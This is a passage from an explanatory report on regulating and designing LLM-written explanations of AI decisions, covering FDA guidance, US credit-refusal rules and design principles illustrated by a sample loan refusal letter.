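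Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. However, Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made more than minor changes without first asking for public comment.

The fourth criterion has no equivalent for patients. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, so an explanation can't exempt it. The FDA refers developers of such software to its other policies, under which it chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. The guidance doesn't describe what an explanation for a patient should contain or how to tell whether the patient has understood it. A company with a general-purpose chatbot might argue that its product isn't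 intended for medical use, even if many people use it that way.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, a refusal notice must state the "principal reasons". If the lender used a credit scoring system, the regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored" and forbids the lender from leaving out any principal reason.

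*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets these rules as requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. It also notes that the rules are meant to discourage discrimination. Without that requirement, a lender that refused someone because of her race could name a harmless factor instead, and she would see no reason to complain.

These rules apply differently to the three faulty letters from the earlier example. The job letter breaks the rule about factors actually scored, because it cites the applicant's unstable job and the model has no input for employment. The income letter cites a factor that the model did score, but gives it as a reason for the refusal when it helped the applicant. The order letter gives both principal reasons but reverses their importance, which the two requirements quoted above don't clearly forbid.

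The official interpretation also allows lenders to identify the principal reasons in more than one way, such as by comparing an applicant with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can change which factors appear most important. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons while both following the rules.

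The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, addressed AI in a 2023 circular. According to *Pramana* (2026), a lender can't simply say that the model rejected someone, or tick a box on the bureau's sample form that doesn't give the actual reason. A circular is only guidance, and an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law, but the duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circular. In November 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reported that the statutory requirements and the official interpretation it relies on were unaffected.

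A lender can meet this duty with a fixed sentence naming the debt ratio and the missed payments, so a cautious lender may decide that a more helpful letter from an LLM isn't worth the legal risk.

### What none of these rules requires

None of these rules requires evidence that an explanation helps people make better decisions. The FDA comes closest, since it says developers may sometimes need to do usability testing to see whether their software meets the fourth criterion. This testing could show whether doctors can review a recommendation, but not whether they accept more wrong ones after reading the explanation.

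The GDPR requires an explanation to be intelligible, but the Court of Justice didn't tell companies to test whether the people who receive it understand it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice. A US refusal notice can comply with the law even if the applicant draws the wrong conclusion from it and spends a year paying off debts that had little effect on the decision.

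The rules on explanation also don't require a bank to justify the factors it uses, although discrimination law may forbid some of them.

In the hypothetical test in the previous section, an explanation led loan officers to accept many more wrong recommendations. That explanation could still satisfy every accuracy requirement discussed here if it described the model accurately. The bank would probably not know about the problem, because none of these rules requires it to run such a test.

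## Principles and design choices for responsible use

The law leaves most design choices to the bank or hospital. It could adopt seven principles, which differ in how much evidence they have behind them:

| Principle | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the reasons and check the text | Invented or reversed reasons | Measured error rates |
| Say what the text is and where it can fail | Misplaced trust | Weak effects on trust ratings |
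| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Experiments, mostly on single decisions |
| Show evidence the reader can check | Believing a claim because it sounds right | People use the evidence, but its effect on mistakes is uncertain |
| Have the LLM argue against the output | One-sided explanations | Argument alone |
| Fit the form to the reader, or give no explanation | Text that misleads particular readers | Experiments with differing results |
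| Release in stages and keep a person who can correct decisions | Harm before anyone notices a fault | Argument alone |

### Compute the reasons, then check the words

The bank should use narrated explanations rather than self-explanations, and have software check each one before anyone reads it. This protects the applicant from a letter that invents a reason or reverses a real one.

Some systems rely mainly on the prompt to keep explanations accurate. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own bank accounts. The prompt tells the LLM to cite only the ten largest of 280 SHAP values and to avoid speculation, and people review the narratives periodically. These reviews can reveal a recurring error, but they can't stop a particular false narrative from reaching an analyst. The credit system that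 reversed three factors in one narrative did so despite similar limits in its prompt. Pratama and Tseng, who built it, recommend checking every text and using a fixed template whenever a text fails the check.

Software can also check the arithmetic. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), a text passes only if every number in it comes from the computed breakdown, and the baseline, the cited contributions and a remainder for everything else add up to the stated result. For our refused applicant, 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.55. If the letter had to show −0.05 beside her income, it would be hard to present her income as a reason for the refusal.

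Another option is to have a second LLM check the text. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small LLMs explain the output of five XAI methods, and between 22% and 41% of the explanations contained errors. They used a different LLM as the checker because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes. In the best pairing, the checker judged 95% of the explanations correctly. The published scores imply that it accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty explanations and rejected about 18 of the 731 good ones, which would reduce the share of faulty explanations reaching users from 22% to about 4%. Another LLM accepted so many faulty explanations as a checker that it offered little protection, so a bank has to test its checker too.

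He and Martens also had five LLMs read each narrative and took a majority vote on what claims it contained. This improved the results for four of the five LLMs that wrote the narratives, probably in part because it reduced false alarms.

The checks take some extra computing, and some applicants will get the fixed template instead of a fuller explanation. Both drawbacks are minor compared with giving an applicant a false reason, so the checker should reject doubtful texts.

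Checking the wording of an explanation cannot fix an unstable model. In Pratama and Tseng's credit system, changing the inputs by 1% moved the predicted probability of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average. A bank's letter could faithfully report a score that would have been quite different if the applicant had rounded her income. The bank should test the model's stability before it explains any decision.

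If an LLM makes the decision, there is no separate risk model to compute the reasons from. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) instead computes SHAP values for the LLM's own predictions and checks the LLM's self-explanations against those values. This takes a lot of computation because SHAP requires running the LLM many times. A mismatch may mean the self-explanation is wrong, but doesn't prove it, because SHAP values also rest on assumptions.

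### Say what the text is and where it can fail

A good disclosure tells the reader that an LLM wrote the text, what information it had, and when the system tends to be wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about an AI's limitations makes their trust in it more accurate.

In one study, 418 UK adults saw an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Participants first received one of five introductions. The most basic had no examples, a second showed confident predictions, a third showed unconfident predictions, and a fourth showed one of each. The limitations group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

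Only the limitations introduction reliably affected how people rated individual cases, and its effect depended on the measure. When the researchers compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance, the limitations group differed significantly from the group without examples on three. For people's estimates of the AI's accuracy, the two groups differed significantly on four of six. There was no lasting effect on general trust in the system once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. People's trust also didn't become more accurate as they saw more cases.

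Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's real performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But part of this gap is built into the measure. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70%, but one saw an AI that was right 60% of the time and the other saw one that was right 90% of the time. The first person is off by 10 points and the second by 20, although their ratings are the same. In the raw trust ratings, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%, so neither had much influence.

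The experiment measured trust, not decisions, and none of the explanations came from an LLM. The difference between trust and decisions matters because, in a study summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false information on their reasoning.

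A bank should disclose that a language model wrote the letter explaining its decision, because disclosure takes little effort and the applicant is entitled to know what she is reading. But the bank shouldn't count on disclosure to protect her from a false letter. Specific statements are probably more useful than general ones. For example, "The model had no information about why you missed a payment" at least tells her what she could add in an appeal.

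### Decide before seeing the AI's answer

A bank can require its loan officers to read the file and record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept an answer automatically. The record also shows when the AI changed an officer's mind, so the bank can check whether the changes were improvements.

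*AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make single decisions. It found no tests of the method as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations with AI. The evidence on single decisions is mixed, since the order made no significant difference to accuracy in the skin study.

Designs that reduce over-reliance on AI demand more effort from users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found such designs frustrating or cumbersome. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, had a similar problem with a tool that lets people edit an LLM's reasoning. An early version stopped at every step for confirmation, which demanded too much attention, so the later version stops only when it needs information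 from the user. The 16 people who tried it felt more in control and more confident in their decisions, but that doesn't show they made better ones.

A bank could likewise ask its officers for a first judgement on only some files. If recording one takes two minutes and an officer handles 20 files a day, recording one for every file takes 40 minutes a day. Limiting this to files with scores close to the threshold would save most of that time, but it would miss the cases where the model is confidently wrong. The bank should therefore add a random sample of the other files.

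### Show evidence the reader can check

An officer can check a claim about missed payments against the applicant's bank statements if she has them in front of her. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence like this when an AI helps them check facts.

Their 208 participants saw eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An LLM had judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants chose either to use the LLM's judgement or to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the LLM had based its answer. Two groups also saw a written explanation, either of the LLM's verdict or of why it was uncertain:

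| Group | Used the LLM's judgement when right | Used it when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the LLM's judgements, right or wrong. Participants said they had relied on the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. Explanations increased over-reliance in several of the experiments described earlier, and Warren and colleagues suggest that they didn't here because participants could check them against the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group saw the evidence. The explanations also quoted the documents, which may have made mistakes easier to spot.

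People who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. This did no visible harm when each claim had two documents, but it could when a loan file contains a year of bank statements.

Where the evidence appears also seems to matter. In this study it was in the same window as the claim, and 64% of participants opened both documents every time. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies clicked links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. A bank should therefore print the relevant entry from the credit record beside the reason it gives, rather than link to it.

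Evidence can also mislead people. In one study that removed the names of sources, some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. In an earlier experiment, doctors gave up right answers when a citation supported a wrong one. Showing evidence on both sides may help. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an approach called Evaluative AI, which presents the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Users must then weigh the evidence themselves, and they may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

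### An LLM that argues back

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* proposes using the LLM as a devil's advocate that challenges an AI's output instead of only putting it into plain language. Suh and colleagues suggest seven strategies. The LLM could flag unreliable explanations, compare SHAP and LIME explanations when they disagree, look for differences between groups, and test how small changes would affect the result. It could also question the user's assumptions, point out the assumptions behind SHAP, and adjust its level of detail to the user's expertise.

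In one loan example, a program reports that an applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more in salary. The LLM generates objections to this explanation and suggests other changes for the loan officer to examine. She is then less likely to treat one convenient explanation as complete.

Suh and colleagues say that their strategies still need testing. They cite an experiment in which people making group decisions found an LLM devil's advocate useful, but that result doesn't show that a devil's advocate would help a loan officer catch a wrongly refused application.

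An LLM can invent objections as easily as reasons, so its objections need the same checks as its explanations. For example, the LLM's warning in one of the sample prompts that "the decision boundary is unstable" has no basis unless a program has tested the model.

If the risk model is right 95% of the time and the LLM challenges every recommendation, 19 of every 20 challenges will be to correct recommendations. Officers might learn to skip the challenges, or start rejecting good recommendations. It would be better for the LLM to object only when a computed result supports the objection, for example when SHAP and LIME disagree about the main factor.

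### Fit the form to the reader

LLM explanations helped people with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, so Cohen and colleagues argue for different strategies for different tasks. The effects also seem to vary by reader, as explanations seem to have made the AI's mistakes more harmful for lay people judging moles but not for radiologists. *Who Does What?* (2026) advises designers to consider whether a tool should make thinking easier for users or push them to think harder. It warns that using an LLM as an explainer may increase automation bias.

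The form of an explanation can also depend on how confident the AI is. Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain several possible answers when confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. This helps with uncertain cases, but if the AI is confident but wrong, the explanation would still be one-sided.

Sometimes it is better to give no explanation. When Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs to a forecast, the LLM's narrative made the unreliable result sound sensible. A system could withhold its narrative when the input is unusual. Ventura and colleagues' experiment used a similar measure, a reliability score for how well an image matched the ones the classifier had learned from. When that score is low, an app could say, "This photo is unlike the ones our system was trained on. Please see a doctor." The patient would know what to do and wouldn't have to judge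 a list of visual signs. This rule still needs to be tested with patients.

A bank can't use this principle to avoid explaining a refusal. It owes the applicant the reasons, so if the LLM's text might mislead her, the bank should send the fixed template instead.

Letting an LLM guess how much detail each reader wants is risky, because someone who writes poorly might get less information about her own case. It would be safer to give everyone the same short explanation and let each person ask for more.

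### Release in stages and keep someone in charge

A staged release limits the number of people a fault can harm before someone finds it. For example, a bank could have an officer approve every decision for the first 100 applicants, review decisions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample.

If officers review *n* cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. The rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean cases, or 0.6% after 500. A rate of 3% might be tolerable for small overdrafts but not for mortgage refusals. A bank should therefore set its review stages according to the error rate it can accept, and return to full review if it finds a serious error.

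The bank's reviewers would also need to check the explanations, because an officer who reviews only the decisions would approve a correct refusal that came with a false reason.

A human reviewer protects applicants only if she can change the outcome, which the officers at the German bank described earlier could not do. She also needs enough time to look at the file, and automation bias can affect her too.

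The case for staged release is mostly common sense. Its main cost is the reviewers' time, which is highest at the start.

### A refusal letter that meets the principles

Suppose our refused applicant spends 45% of her income on debts, and the bank's records show two missed payments. Before writing to her, the bank reruns the risk model twice. Without the missed payments, her score is 0.41. With the missed payments but a debt ratio of 38%, it is 0.49. The bank could then send this letter:

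> We have refused your loan application. Our computer model gave you a risk score of 0.55, and we refuse applications that score above 0.50. The average score is 0.20. Your debt payments, which take 45% of your income, added 0.25, and two missed payments added 0.15. Your income lowered your score by 0.05. The missed payments were in March and April on a credit card ending in 4417. If this is not your card, please tell us, and we will correct your record and reconsider your application. We ran the model again to see what would have changed the result. Your score would have been 0.41 without the missed payments, or 0.49 with debt payments of 38% of your income. Either score is below our limit. An AI system wrote this letter from the model's figures, and a program checked it. The AI system did not make the decision. The model relies on our records even when they are wrong. Ana Ruiz, a loan officer,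 can change this decision. You can reach her on the number above.

The third paragraph matters most to this applicant. Four digits of the card number let her see at once that the missed payments aren't hers, whereas "two missed payments" alone might make her wonder what she has forgotten. The digits reveal little about the customer who owns the card.

The numbers add up to her score, so a program can check them. The advice comes from rerunning the model instead of from the SHAP values. The letter also leaves out background about why debt is risky, which the bank's staff would have to approve.

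Two of the principles apply to the officer instead. Ms Ruiz reads the file and records her own decision before she sees the score. The LLM can then prompt her to check whether the card ending in 4417 appears in the applicant's bank statements, which may make an appeal unnecessary.

The bank would still have to test this letter. It could give versions to people who have been refused loans and ask what they would do next. If many said they would start paying off debts without looking at the card number, the question about the card should come first.

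### Where the principles conflict

A short letter often can't be complete. This one covers all three of the model's inputs, but Pratama and Tseng's system had 17, and it took six factors to account for 80% of the total attribution for the typical applicant. A letter that named only two would be easier to read but could leave out the one that is wrong.

The bank could keep adding factors to the letter until those left out are too small to matter. Our applicant is 0.05 over the limit, so the bank could stop once the absolute SHAP values of the remaining factors add up to less than 0.05. It should use absolute values because +0.10 and −0.10 would otherwise cancel out. This is only a rough guide, since SHAP values aren't causal effects. The bank should also attach a list of all the data it used, because a factor with a small SHAP value can still be based on incorrect data.

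Showing more evidence can also conflict with privacy. A full credit record would make the error obvious to our applicant, but it might give her another customer's address.

Extra steps can stop a loan officer from accepting a wrong recommendation, but they can also stop an applicant from appealing a wrong refusal. People with little time, poor eyesight or limited English would be the first to give up. The bank should therefore add steps only for its officers, who are paid for the extra minutes and have the power to refuse the loan, and let applicants challenge a refusal with one phone call.
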